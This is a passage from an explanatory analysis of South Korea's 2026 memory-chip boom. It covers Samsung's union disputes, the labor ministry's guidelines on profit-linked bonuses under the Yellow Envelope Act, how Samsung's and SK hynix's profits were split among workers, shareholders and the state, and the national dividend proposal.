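On December 1, SELU and the device union both asked for 2027 talks. SELU reported 53,595 members and the device union 31,235 (박, 2026, *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동*). SELU wants to be the sole negotiator for all the unions and is prioritizing better treatment of foundry and chip-design workers. The device union wants joint talks, a bonus fund based on the whole company's results and the same basic raise for everyone.

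If Samsung's unions can't agree on a representative, the law gives the role to the union with more than half of the participating unions' combined members. SELU can qualify even though it no longer represents half of Samsung's employees. If no union has that majority, the unions have to form a joint team.

SELU expects to qualify, and 박 considers this likely, but the margin could be small. If the National Union still had the 22,700 members it had in July, the three largest unions would have 107,530 members together, and SELU would be about 170 short of a majority. The margin may be larger, because the National Union has been losing members and some people may belong to more than one union. The number of unions has also grown to seven, and a former SELU branch leader founded one of the two newest in November (류, 2026, *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*).

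The National Union had cooperated with SELU in May but later turned against the chip bonus. At a meeting on December 3, 55 percent of its members voted, and more than 96 percent of them backed rejecting that part of the agreement and demanding new talks. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest, according to *DS 대의원 전원 사퇴···전삼노, 특별성과급 놓고 '내홍'* (고, 2026). The union plans to ask a court to block the payment due in spring 2027.

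The National Union argues that it authorized SELU to negotiate wages for 2026, not a bonus scheme lasting until 2035. Unlike the device union, it stayed in the joint bargaining team and took part in the vote, so the reasoning that defeated the earlier lawsuit doesn't apply to it in the same way. But its negotiators signed the agreement on May 27, and SELU says the National Union later asked Samsung to carry out the agreement. 박 reports that Samsung refused on December 7 to renegotiate the bonus. If the unions settle who will represent them without further challenges, the 2027 talks could begin in early January, before chip workers receive the first shares under the 2026 agreement.

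## The Korean dispute over whether unions may bargain for a share of profit

On September 3, 2026, South Korea's labor ministry announced that unions could not force an employer to bargain over a share of its profit, or lawfully strike for one. By then, SK hynix and Samsung had promised their chip workers a share of profit for ten years, and unions in other industries were asking for as much as 30 percent. The ministry was interpreting the Yellow Envelope Act, a trade union law that had widened the scope of bargaining six months earlier.

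### What the Yellow Envelope Act changed

The Act took effect on March 10, 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Younghoon* (2026). Its nickname comes from the yellow envelopes in which supporters sent money to car workers whom a court had ordered to pay damages for a strike.

The law previously defined an employer as the business owner, its managers and anyone acting for the owner. It defined a labor dispute as a disagreement over conditions such as wages, hours, welfare and dismissal. The revision extends both definitions, as the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim explains. A company can now count as the employer of people it has no contract with, such as a subcontractor's staff, if it has real control over their working conditions. A dispute can now also concern a worker's employment status, an employer's clear breach of a collective agreement, or a management decision that affects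 working conditions.

Park (2026) reports that the broader definition encouraged some unions to make demands they would once have considered out of reach. But it doesn't explain the demands for profit-linked bonuses well. In September 2025, six months before the Act took effect, SK hynix agreed to pay workers a tenth of its operating profit, and pay was already a subject of bargaining under the old definition. The success of SK hynix's workers gave other unions a simpler reason to ask for profit-linked bonuses.

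The Act mattered more in a dispute over where to build chip plants. Samsung's union argued that the company needed its approval to build plants around the southwestern city of Gwangju, because employees might have to move there. The plants are part of an 800 trillion won ($589 billion) corporate investment plan that the government announced in June. Under the old law, a union would have struggled to call an investment decision a labor dispute.

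### Demands spread beyond the chipmakers

The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) lists what unions at other large Korean companies wanted by July.

| Company | Main business | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor | Cars | Up to 30 percent of consolidated profit |
| HD Hyundai Heavy Industries | Ships | At least 30 percent of operating profit |
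| LG Uplus | Telecoms | At least 30 percent of operating profit |
| Kakao | Messaging and internet services | Up to 15 percent of operating profit |
| Hanwha Aerospace | Engines and weapons | No cap on bonuses |
| HD Hyundai Electric | Electrical equipment | No cap on bonuses |

Thousands of Kakao employees went on strike in June, the first strike in the company's history. Hyundai's assembly workers began a three-day partial strike on July 13. The news agency Yonhap estimated that it could cost the company more than 18.7 billion won (about $13 million) an hour. The union at Naver, the largest Korean search engine, was forming a coalition with unions at affiliated companies.

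Unions at Micron, the third big memory maker, made similar demands. Its Taiwanese unions, which have about 10,000 members, asked for 15 percent of operating profit and cited the Korean agreements (박, 2026, *AI 호황에 성과급 눈높이도 '쑥'…메모리 3사 모두 노사갈등*). By late October they had announced a strike (고).

Most of these percentages are higher than those that SK hynix and Samsung agreed to, probably because these companies earn much less per employee. At a company with a profit of 50 million won per employee, a 30 percent bonus comes to only 15 million won each, compared with about 700 million won at SK hynix. But a high percentage is riskier for a company that earns little or no economic rent. Suppose a manufacturer has 10 trillion won of capital and an operating profit of 900 billion won, and its investors could earn 8 percent elsewhere. Leaving aside interest and tax, a 30 percent bonus leaves 630 billion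 won, less than the 800 billion won its investors could earn elsewhere. If a memory maker with the same capital earned 9 trillion won, it would still have 6.3 trillion won after paying the same percentage. The case for sharing a windfall therefore doesn't automatically apply to carmakers or telecom companies.

Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, told Bloomberg that such agreements are almost "a free option for the workers", because workers receive the bonus in a boom and Korean law makes it hard to dismiss them in a downturn.

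Some of these disputes are also about jobs. Hyundai's union said that no robot could enter a factory without its agreement, and it demanded a say before the company invests in new technology.

### Workers at subcontractors

SK hynix and Samsung divide their bonus pools among their own employees, so a subcontractor's technician working in the same plant gets no share. Large companies already paid much more than smaller ones before the boom. Statistics Korea put average monthly pay in 2023 at 5.93 million won (about $4,500) at large companies and 2.98 million won at small and medium-sized ones. These figures cover the whole economy, and many small companies are not subcontractors, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between chipmakers and their subcontractors. A bonus of 714 million won, the widely quoted forecast for SK hynix in 2026, equals about 20 years of average pay at a smaller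 company.

메트로신문's *삼성電 이어 SK하이닉스까지…대기업 달리는데 中企 임금 어쩌나* (2026) reported in June that the bonuses had alarmed small businesses, which expected them to affect their own workers' pay. A small supplier may have to pay its best technicians more to keep them from leaving for a chipmaker, even though it earned none of the windfall.

Subcontracted workers have mostly asked for the right to negotiate with the company that controls their work. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), one of the country's two big union federations, called a general strike on July 15 to demand that principal companies accept responsibility as employers and bargain directly with these workers. The Act provides a way to seek such bargaining, but the labor ministry's main test is whether the principal company has "structural control" over conditions such as hours, breaks and work schedules. A chipmaker that sets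 the shifts in its plant might have to bargain over them but could still argue that the subcontractor decides pay.

Cost is not the main obstacle to paying subcontracted workers a bonus. Giving 10,000 of them the equivalent of a year's pay at a smaller company would cost SK hynix about 360 billion won ($270 million), or 1.4 percent of a 25 trillion won bonus pool. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, has suggested that SK hynix may have to revise its bonus system if large payouts harm shareholders, suppliers or the wider industry. His comment partly acknowledges the problem, but it doesn't give subcontracted workers any money or a place in the talks.

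### The guidelines of September 3

President Lee Jae Myung asked for clearer limits at a cabinet meeting on July 21. He said building a plant near Gwangju should not be a reason to strike, and questioned whether a demand for a fixed share of operating profit could be a reason to strike. The labor ministry issued its guidelines six weeks later.

The dispute depends on the distinction between mandatory and voluntary subjects of bargaining. An employer that refuses without good reason to discuss a mandatory subject commits an unfair labor practice, and a union can lawfully strike over that subject once mediation has failed. The two sides can also reach a valid agreement on a voluntary subject, but the employer may decline to discuss it, and the union can't lawfully strike over it.

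The table shows how the ministry classifies some typical demands, based on Money Today's *Government* (2026) and a summary by Shin & Kim. The amounts are illustrative.

| Demand | Can be a mandatory subject? |
|---|---|
| 10 percent of operating profit | No |
| A multiple of base pay that rises in steps with profit | No |
| 300 percent of base pay | Yes |
| 20 million won per employee | Yes |
| Stopping a new plant | No |
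| Terms of transfer to a new plant, once staffing plans are concrete | Yes |
| Replacing the company's management | No |

The rule covers bonuses tied to revenue and net profit as well as operating profit. The ministry argues that a company also needs its profit for research, investment and dividends, and that promising part of it in advance restricts management and may harm parties outside the negotiations. Vice Minister Kwon Chang-jun named shareholders and creditors among these parties, according to The Korea Herald, and the guidelines also include the state.

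Harm to shareholders and the state is a weak reason for treating a share of profit differently from salary, because an ordinary raise also leaves them with less. In the earlier example of a company with 100 units of revenue, a raise of 6 units would have cost them the same amount as the bonus did. The argument about advance promises is better, because a company that commits a tenth of its profit until 2035 does so before anyone knows how much it will earn or need to invest.

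The guidelines don't bind the courts. The ministry chose them because changing an enforcement decree, which has legal force, would have taken at least three months. But a union must go through mediation before it can strike, and the Labor Relations Commission, which runs the mediation, will apply the guidelines. According to fnnews, the commission will first advise the union to change its demand and, if the union refuses, tell it that the subject is not a valid labor dispute. The guidelines can therefore delay a strike before a judge has reviewed them.

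Labor Minister Kim Younghoon, a former labor activist, defended the guidelines on the radio on September 8. When asked, he said Samsung's planned strike would have been illegal if the guidelines had existed earlier, according to *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance* (Lim, 2026). Yet the talks he had joined in May produced a profit-linked bonus.

A court might have disagreed with Kim, because Samsung's unions had other demands too, and under Supreme Court precedent the legality of a strike depends largely on its main purpose. Kim also said the guidelines were aimed at unions claiming a share of profit before the company had paid tax. That can't be the whole reason for the rule, because the rule also excludes bonuses based on net profit, which is calculated after tax.

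### Why unions call the line arbitrary

The Federation of Korean Trade Unions, the other big federation, called the distinction between profit and salary "arbitrary" and demanded that the ministry withdraw the guidelines, as 박 reports. It argues that a bonus is pay however the two sides calculate it, and that a ministry can't use guidelines to limit constitutional rights. The KCTU had already argued, in reply to President Lee, that negotiating over how to share the gains from work is one of a union's most basic tasks.

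Some arithmetic supports the unions. Take a company with an operating profit of 250 trillion won and 35,000 employees who earn an average of 100 million won. A bonus of a tenth of profit would cost 25 trillion won, the same as a bonus of about 714 percent of salary. Under the guidelines, the union can strike for the percentage of salary but not for the share of profit. Shin & Kim point out the same gap, saying it remains unclear whether a union could demand, for example, 500 percent of salary simply because the company had made a huge profit. At the company above, that bonus would cost 17.5 trillion won, or 7 percent of operating profit.

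The demand by Samsung's device workers for 1,000 shares each also seems to be permitted, because the number is fixed.

A bonus based on salary can also cost the company more than one based on profit. If profit falls by 90 percent, a bonus set at 10 percent of profit falls from 25 trillion won to 2.5 trillion won, while one set at 714 percent of salary stays at 25 trillion won until it is renegotiated. The ministry could answer that unions would normally ask for a salary-based bonus one year at a time, which would leave later profits uncommitted. But that is an objection to multi-year agreements, and the guidelines also exclude a share of a single year's profit.

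The guidelines also favor workers who already have an agreement. The ministry says it will not apply them to existing deals, so SK hynix's employees and Samsung's chip workers keep their ten-year bonuses. Workers who seek a similar deal later need their employer's consent. Samsung can now refuse, with little legal risk, to discuss the company-wide bonus fund that its device workers want. Subcontracted workers have even less chance of a share of the chipmakers' profit.

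The guidelines reduce unions' bargaining power but do not stop rivals from offering workers jobs. They will therefore probably weaken the bargaining position of assembly workers more than that of scarce engineers, because a company has to pay engineers well to keep them, whether or not they can strike.

### Which Samsung bonuses count as wages

The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction on January 29, 2026, in a case about Samsung's older bonuses. Korean employers must pay departing staff about one month's average wages for each year of service, so former employees would receive more if their bonuses counted as wages. The court had counted bonuses at public institutions as wages in 2018, but lower courts disagreed about bonuses at private companies.

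BKL's *Private-Sector Performance Bonuses as "Wages"* (2026), a summary by a Seoul law firm, explains how the court treated Samsung's two bonuses:

| | Target incentive | Performance incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 120 percent of monthly base pay, adjusted for the unit's grade | 20 percent of the unit's profit after tax and the cost of capital |
| Size | 0 to 10 percent of annual salary | 0 to 50 percent of annual salary |
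| Counts as wages | Yes | No |

The court treated the target incentive as payment for work because Samsung fixed the base amount in advance, the payments varied little, and employees could affect their unit's grade. The performance incentive depended on markets, capital and management decisions as well as on work, so the court saw it as a way to distribute business results after the fact. An employee could do the same work in two years and get half a year's salary in one and nothing in the other. Because Samsung deducted the cost of capital before calculating the performance incentive, employees were sharing something close to economic rent.

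For a worker with 20 years of service and average wages of 8 million won a month, severance pay would be about 160 million won. Counting a target incentive worth a tenth of annual salary as wages adds 16 million won. Counting a profit-linked bonus of 714 million won a year would add 1.19 billion won ($900,000). The ruling excludes such bonuses from wages, which makes large ones much cheaper for employers than they might have been. In *Supreme Court partially recognises performance bonuses as wages*, Kim, Cho and colleagues expect the inclusion of the target incentive to affect wage structures and severance pay significantly.

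The ruling supports the ministry's view that a share of profit differs from ordinary pay, but it does not settle whether a union can strike for a share. The court was deciding what counts as wages under the Labor Standards Act. The trade union law also covers welfare and other treatment, so a payment that does not count as wages could still be a subject of bargaining.

The guidelines encourage unions to ask for a bonus set at a fixed percentage of salary. A regular bonus of that kind looks more like the target incentive, so under the ruling, a company that agrees to one may later have to pay more severance too.

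### Why employers want narrower limits

Business groups mostly welcomed the rule on bonuses but objected to the rule on new plants. Under the guidelines, a union can't bargain over the decision to build a plant while its effect on staff is only a possibility. Once the company has announced transfers or layoffs or made concrete staffing plans, the union can bargain over the terms. The same rule applies to selling a business or introducing AI.

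The Korea Employers Federation (KEF) wants transfers excluded too. It argues that a new chip plant needs experienced engineers from existing plants because companies can't hire enough of them elsewhere. A dispute over transfers could therefore leave an expensive new plant idle, according to Financial News' *KEF* (2026). This concern is serious during a chip shortage because each month of delay costs a great deal, and a union could use that pressure to win unrelated demands. Shin & Kim similarly suspect that the guidelines may only postpone strikes until the staffing plans are ready.

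The KEF goes too far when it says that such transfers generally don't make workers' conditions worse. An engineer who moved from Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, to Gwangju would need a new home and perhaps a new school for their children. The guidelines allow bargaining over relocation costs, changes of job and working hours, which are ordinary working conditions even under the old law's definition.

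The KEF complains that the guidelines don't explain when a bonus counts as wages or another working condition. It wants the ministry to use the criteria that courts have already set, and the National Assembly to amend the Act. Park Ji-soon, a law professor at Korea University, agrees that new legislation is necessary, because almost all management decisions affect workers. Opposition lawmakers want to restrict disputes to working conditions, which would reverse part of the change made in March.

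### Shareholders and the proposed vote

Some shareholders object to the agreements themselves. In July, the Korea Shareholders Movement Headquarters filed police complaints against the chief executives of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. It also filed a complaint against the labor minister with the agency that investigates corruption among senior officials (Nam, 2026, *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*). The group argues that the companies had no duty to bargain over the share of profit they gave away. It wants binding rules instead of guidelines, and a law stating that profit distribution is not a working condition.

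The group has a reasonable complaint about procedure, since two managements promised about a tenth of their companies' profit over ten years without first asking shareholders, but that falls far short of showing a crime. A company may agree to terms it could have refused, and September's guidelines confirm that voluntary agreements on profit-linked bonuses are valid. Directors could also reasonably decide that a bonus would cost shareholders less than strikes and losing engineers to a competitor.

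The industry ministry's first idea, in June, was to require a board review and a shareholder vote for bonuses above a certain size, according to 황. On August 6 the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said the government was discussing changes to the Commercial Act and the capital markets law that would make shareholder approval compulsory for bonuses linked to operating profit. He argued that shareholders own the company and investors bear the risk, yet neither had taken part in the debate. At that point the government had published neither a threshold nor a date for the change.

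Companies have mixed feelings about it. They want protection from strikes over profit, but the news site NewsTomato reports that they also fear losing some freedom to set pay. A manager who needs to settle a dispute quickly would have to make an offer that shareholders could reject months later.

Shareholders already vote on bonuses paid in treasury shares, and the minister's proposal would give them the same control over cash bonuses. This would matter most at SK hynix, which has promised to pay in cash if its shareholders reject the share plan. If the new rule covered existing agreements, shareholders could block the cash as well, so a union would need their approval for a bonus it had already negotiated with management.

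## Where the rest of Samsung's and SK hynix's 2026 profit went

SK hynix and Samsung promised their chip workers roughly a tenth of operating profit. Most of the rest went to the state as corporate tax or stayed in the companies. Shareholders received little in dividends during the first nine months of 2026, though those who had bought shares before the boom had large unrealized gains.

### SK hynix, January to September

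SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share sale, says that wage costs rose in the first quarter mainly because of "accrued bonuses", which employees had earned but not yet received. The amounts are consistent with this explanation, since costs other than materials and depreciation rose by about 3.9 trillion won from a year earlier, while a tenth of operating profit rose by about 3.0 trillion won. SK hynix's reported operating profit of 181.5 trillion won ($137 billion) for the nine months is therefore the amount left after the bonus.

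The prospectus also says that the bonus program uses 10 percent of operating profit under Korean accounting rules, which deduct the bonus before calculating that profit. This suggests that the bonus pool is the smaller of the two possible amounts, 18.1 trillion won rather than 20.2 trillion won.

| SK hynix, January–September 2026 | Trillion won | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit before bonuses | 200 | Calculated |
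| Bonus pool | −18 | Calculated |
| **Reported operating profit** | **182** | Reported |
| Investment gains and other items | +41 | Estimated |
| Corporate tax | −49 | Estimated |
| **Net profit** | **174** | Reported |
| Dividends for the three quarters | −15 | Reported; 14 approved in October |
| Share buybacks | −40 | Reported as complete by late October |
| **Kept** | **119** | Calculated |

The tax estimate assumes that SK hynix paid 21.8 percent of its pre-tax profit in tax, the same share as in the first quarter. If it paid the full rate of 27.5 percent in the other two quarters, the tax would be about 13 trillion won higher.

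Investment gains came largely from SK hynix's stake in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory whose value rose sharply during the same shortage. These gains make net profit a poor guide to the chip business. In the second quarter, SK hynix's net profit was 93.9 trillion won, far more than its operating profit. According to *SK하이닉스, 순이익 58% 급감···환차손·2분기 투자이익 기저효과* (신, 2026), net profit fell 58 percent in the third quarter because investments lost value and the won strengthened, although operating profit rose 38 percent. Some of the 119 trillion won that SK hynix kept is therefore a paper gain that it can't spend on building plants.

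SK hynix's buyback looks less generous given that the company expected its American share sale to raise about $28 billion, or 43 trillion won, slightly more than the buyback cost. New investors had supplied about as much cash as the selling shareholders received.

The sale of new shares also explains roughly half of the growth in SK hynix's net cash (cash minus debt), which rose from about 13 trillion won at the end of 2025 to 98.7 trillion won at the end of September 2026.

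Part of the profit SK hynix keeps goes to capital spending. It spent 7.7 trillion won on plants and equipment in the first quarter, and plans to spend considerably more in 2026 than the 27.5 trillion won it spent in 2025. The four big projects in its prospectus will cost about 56 trillion won, not counting equipment for the new Yongin plant. Herald Business reports that another 12 trillion won will go to ASML's machines by the end of 2027. It also reports that the chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, wants more than 100 trillion won in net cash so that SK hynix can keep investing under any circumstances. That aim is reasonable after the losses of 2023, but the company had almost reached it by September.

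### Samsung, January to September

Samsung follows the same accounting rules, so its operating profit should also be net of the bonuses its workers have earned. The table covers the whole company, but Samsung's bonus pool covers only chip workers.

| Samsung, January–September 2026 | Trillion won | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit before chip bonuses | 284 | Calculated |
| Chip bonus pool | −30 | Calculated at 12 percent |
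| **Operating profit** | **254** | Calculated from division results |
| Corporate tax | −60 | Estimated |
| **Net profit** | **194** | Reported |
| Dividends for the three quarters | −35 | Reported; 30 approved in October |
| **Kept** | **159** | Calculated |

The tax estimate uses Samsung's third-quarter rate of about 24% (23.4 trillion won of income tax on 98.5 trillion won of pre-tax profit). Investment and currency items roughly cancel out over the nine months.

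Samsung also spent 12.5 trillion won on its own shares in the third quarter, as 鲍 reports. The table leaves this out because the shares seem to be mostly for staff, and deducting both the bonus and the shares that will pay for it would count the same money twice. Lee (2026), in *Record profits fail to impress Samsung investors*, cites an analyst who put the buybacks intended for employee compensation at 15 trillion won. Samsung's figure for shareholder returns made or planned by October, 35 trillion won, also equals its three quarterly dividends without any buybacks.

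Samsung spent 41 trillion won on plants and equipment in the second and third quarters, about half of its plan for the year. Its net cash still grew by 30 trillion won in the third quarter, to 197.6 trillion won.

### Half of free cash flow

Both companies have promised shareholders at least half of their free cash flow, which is the cash from running the business minus capital spending. In the third quarter, Samsung brought in 98.6 trillion won in cash from its operations and spent 26.9 trillion won on plants and equipment. That left 71.7 trillion won, half of which is about 36 trillion won.

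Samsung's policy covers 2024 to 2026 together. Samsung's *Year-End Dividend for FY 2025* sets the regular dividend at 9.8 trillion won a year, and the board can pay out more if half of free cash flow exceeds the regular dividends. Samsung expects total returns of 90 trillion to 110 trillion won ($68 billion to $83 billion) for 2026, but won't decide how to pay most of this until January 2027. SK hynix's pledge covers 2025 to 2027.

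Investment reduces the payout under this formula sooner than it reduces the workers' bonus. If Samsung spends an extra 10 trillion won on a chip plant, free cash flow immediately falls by 10 trillion won and the promised payout by 5 trillion won. The bonus hardly changes that year, because the plant's depreciation comes later. Shareholders own the new plant, though, so some of their return is delayed rather than lost.

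The next table separates money already paid from money approved or promised.

| Trillion won | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends paid, January–September | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Third-quarter dividend, approved in October | 14 | 30 |
| Completed buybacks counted as shareholder returns | 40 | None |
| Total returns planned for 2026 | About 100 | 90–110 |
| Not yet paid or approved as dividends, or bought back, by late October | About 45 | 55–75 |

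The first row includes year-end dividends for 2025, which shareholders received in 2026. SK hynix plans at least 30 trillion won in dividends and more than 60 trillion won in buybacks and cancellations, according to Nam. Canceling shares gives each remaining share a larger part of the company, but half of the buybacks that the board approved in October won't do this because those shares are for staff.

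### Why dividends looked so small

A dividend payout ratio is the percentage of net profit that a company pays out as dividends. At the end of September it was 18 percent at Samsung and 8.4 percent at SK hynix, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix dividend payout ratios surge through Q3* (2026). Even these figures count the large dividends that the boards approved a month later. At the end of June the ratios were 4.1 and 0.4 percent.

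The ratios were low because the companies had fixed their regular dividends before profits soared. SK hynix paid 375 won a share for each of the first two quarters of 2026, the same as a year earlier, and Samsung paid 372 and 374 won. Half of free cash flow is also less than half of profit when a company is building plants, and both companies left part of the payout for later. The ratios also exclude buybacks, on which SK hynix spent 40 trillion won. With those included, SK hynix returned about 31 percent of its nine-month net profit.

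Shareholders gained mostly from rising share prices. SK hynix's shares closed at 1,263,000 won on October 23, 2026, up from their highest 2024 close of 241,000 won. That increase of about 1.02 million won was roughly 50 times the 20,750 won per share in dividends for the first three quarters of 2026. Samsung's shares rose about 296 percent between September 2025 and early October 2026.

People who bought later fared badly. SK hynix shares fell 57 percent between June 22 and October 23. A buyer at the June peak was down 1.66 million won per share, and the third-quarter dividend of 20,000 won offset about 1 percent of that loss. Samsung's shares were 44 percent below their high.

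Investors were also disappointed that Samsung had kept its payout at half of free cash flow and announced no new buybacks to reduce the number of shares (Nam, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix shareholder return policies in focus ahead of Q3 earnings*). Samsung's shares fell 4.1 percent on October 29 after it put off further details until January (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed*).

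SK hynix's shares had risen about 11 percent during trading the day before, when it announced its plan to return 100 trillion won. In July they had closed down 9.6 percent after the company said the rules on its American share sale prevented it from saying how much it would return, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 곽노정이 직접 답하자 주가 11%↑…삼성전자에 쏠린 눈*. Payout plans probably affected the share price on both days, but SK hynix's profit also missed forecasts in July and beat them in October, and the wider market moved in the same direction as the shares both times.

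### Who the shareholders are

The table shows approximate common shareholdings around the end of 2025, except for SK Square's minimum stake, which comes from the 2026 prospectus.

| | Samsung | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | About 50% | A little over 50% |
| Founding family and group companies | About 20% | At least 20% |
| National Pension Service | 7–8% | 7–8% |
| Korean households and other domestic investors | About 20% | About 20% |

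On these figures, around 22 trillion won of the two companies' third-quarter dividends went to foreigners and a little over 3 trillion won to the National Pension Service, which manages the country's public pension fund. The domestic share may have grown since, because foreigners were selling in the autumn while Korean households were buying. On October 8, retail investors bought a net 960 billion won of Samsung shares.

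Control of SK hynix is much more concentrated than the right to its profits. SK Square, a holding company, owns a fifth of SK hynix. SK Inc. owns just under a third of SK Square, and Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, owns about 18 percent of SK Inc. Multiplying these stakes gives Chey a claim on only about 1 percent of SK hynix's profit, although his group is its largest shareholder. At Samsung, the Lee family directly owns about 5 percent. The insurers Samsung Life and Samsung Fire and the construction and trading company Samsung C&T together hold about 15 percent.

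Ownership rules affect how the companies can return money to shareholders. Korean financial firms may not hold more than a combined 10 percent of a company outside finance, and Samsung Life and Samsung Fire are already close to that limit in Samsung Electronics. If they own 9.9 of every 100 shares and Samsung cancels two of the others, their stake rises to 10.1 percent and they have to sell some shares. Samsung can avoid this by paying dividends or canceling preferred shares, which usually carry no vote. SK Square, by contrast, must keep at least 20 percent of SK hynix, which limited how many new shares SK hynix could sell in the United States.

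### Tax on one extra million won

When a company pays a bonus, the state loses corporate tax but collects income tax. At 2026 rates, a large company pays 27.5 percent, including local tax, on each extra won of profit. An SK hynix employee with an average bonus would have taxable income between 500 million and 1 billion won, and would pay 46.2 percent on each extra won in that range. The table compares the tax collected when the company keeps the profit, when it pays a bonus, and when it pays its after-tax profit as a dividend to a Korean household at the standard withholding rate of 15.4 percent.

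| Tax on 1 million won | Kept as profit | Paid as a dividend | Paid as a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 275,000 | 275,000 | 0 |
| Personal tax | 0 | 111,650 | 462,000 |
| **Total tax** | **275,000** | **386,650** | **462,000** |
| Left over | 725,000 | 613,350 | 538,000 |

The state therefore collects 187,000 won more if the company pays the million won as a bonus than if it keeps the money. The employee's rate is 49.5 percent on taxable income above 1 billion won, which raises the difference to 220,000 won. Only employees with taxable income below 88 million won pay a slightly lower rate than the company. The comparison excludes social insurance contributions.

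The first part of the average employee's bonus falls into lower tax brackets, so income tax takes about 43 percent of the bonus earned through September. At that rate, the state collects about 7.8 trillion won ($5.9 billion) from the whole pool of 18.1 trillion won, compared with 5.0 trillion won in corporate tax if SK hynix had kept the money. The higher tax revenue further weakens the labor ministry's argument that profit-linked bonuses may harm the state.

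Profit the companies keep may produce more tax later, when they pay it out as dividends. But if it raises the share price instead, most Korean households owe no tax on the gain when they sell their shares.

### What SK hynix's workers gained from the boom

The following estimate of the workers' pass-through share and elasticity starts from 2024 because SK hynix was already profitable and the old cap on bonuses still applied. It assumes 35,000 employees in both 2024 and 2026, and an average salary of 100 million won in 2024, followed by raises of 6 and 6.3 percent. The 2026 figures include October's forecast for the last quarter.

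| Per employee, million won | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100 | 113 |
| Bonus | 50 | 768 |
| **Total pay** | **150** | **881** |
| **Operating profit after bonuses** | **671** | **7,680** |

At SK hynix, pay rose by 731 million won and operating profit by 7,009 million won, so workers received 9.4 percent of the combined gain. In the American patent study, Kline and colleagues found a pass-through share of 29 percent, with a range of 10 to 57 percent. The SK hynix estimate is just below that range.

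The elasticity of pay with respect to profit gives the opposite impression. Economists usually calculate it from logarithms, which matters when changes are this large. Pay rose by a factor of 5.9 and profit by a factor of 11.4, so the elasticity is ln(5.9) ÷ ln(11.4), or about 0.7. Adding 25 million won to 2024 pay, to allow for a special bonus above the cap, lowers it only to about 0.66. The patent study implied about 0.06. With respect to value added per worker, SK hynix's elasticity is about 0.9, compared with the averages of 0.08 to 0.16 that Card and colleagues found.

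The two measures differ because SK hynix's operating profit per employee was already more than four times pay in 2024, while pay at the American firms was about six times profit.

The comparison with research is imperfect because it attributes the whole increase in pay to profit. Part of the increase comes from removing the cap, and Samsung's competing offers may also have raised pay. The gain is also easier to lose than the raises in most studies. If operating profit fell by half from its 2026 level, total pay would fall by about 44 percent.

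Each group's share of the surplus is the better measure of who captured the boom, and tax changes those shares considerably. If the surplus before bonuses rises by 100 won, about 9 won goes to employees, who keep 5 after income tax. The state receives about 29 won from the company and its employees together, before any investment tax credits, and the owners keep about 66.

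## South Korea's tax windfall, the national dividend proposal and the Future Fund

The South Korean state collects roughly 29 won of every extra 100 won that SK hynix earns, so the memory boom has caused a dispute over tax revenue. In May 2026 the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed returning part of the boom's gains to all citizens as a "national dividend". By December the idea had become the Future Fund, which will pay for government programs and build a reserve, but won't pay citizens a dividend.

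### Receipts that follow the memory market

| Year | Corporate tax (trillion won) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 103.6 | Collected |
| 2024 | 62.5 | Collected |
| 2025 | 84.6 | Calculated |
| 2026 | 136.4 | Forecast |
| 2027 | 216.7 | Forecast |

The ministry forecasts that corporate tax will bring in 216.7 trillion won ($161 billion) in 2027, three and a half times as much as in 2024. That would exceed income tax revenue for the first time since 2012. The figures for 2022, 2024 and 2027 come from Park (2026), *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*. The 2026 forecast comes from Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026), and the 2025 figure is calculated from its growth rate of 61.2 percent.

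The government's tax revenue forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions. Receipts fell short of the budget by 56.4 trillion won in 2023 and 30.8 trillion won in 2024. The original 2026 budget assumed 390.2 trillion won in total tax revenue, but the government raised its forecast to 415.4 trillion won in April and 478.6 trillion won ($353 billion) in September.

Corporate tax is hard to predict partly because companies pay it months after they earn the profit. Companies whose year ends in December pay tax on their first-half profit in August and settle the rest the following spring. Members of large business groups must base the August payment on their actual first-half accounts, according to Shin & Kim's *2026년 귀속 법인세 중간예납 신고분부터 적용되는 주요 개정세법* (2026). Profit earned between July and December therefore produces no corporate tax until the next year.

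Suppose a chipmaker earns 100 in the first half of 2026, 200 in the second half, 200 in the first half of 2027 and then nothing. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it pays 25 in August 2026, 50 in spring 2027, 50 in August 2027 and nothing in 2028. Its profit falls by a third between 2026 and 2027, but the tax it pays on these profits rises from 25 to 100.

Tax payments also lagged profits after the memory boom of 2018. Samsung and SK hynix paid a record 15.6 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2019, although the memory market had already turned down, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). In 2026, the delay initially kept the boom from showing clearly in tax receipts. From January to July, corporate tax receipts were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, as Jun (2026) reported in *Chip boom set to push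 Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*. With the interim payments included, the increase through September was 51.9 trillion won.

Other taxes respond sooner than corporate tax but depend on the same boom. Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026) reports that income tax rose by 15.7 trillion won over those nine months, partly because of bonuses. Two taxes linked to share trading brought in another 17.8 trillion won. A slump in memory chips would probably reduce bonuses and share trading before it reduced corporate tax.

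### The national dividend

Kim proposed on Facebook that part of the gains from AI infrastructure should go back to everyone. He argued that these gains did not belong to particular companies alone, because the whole population had spent half a century building the industrial base behind them.

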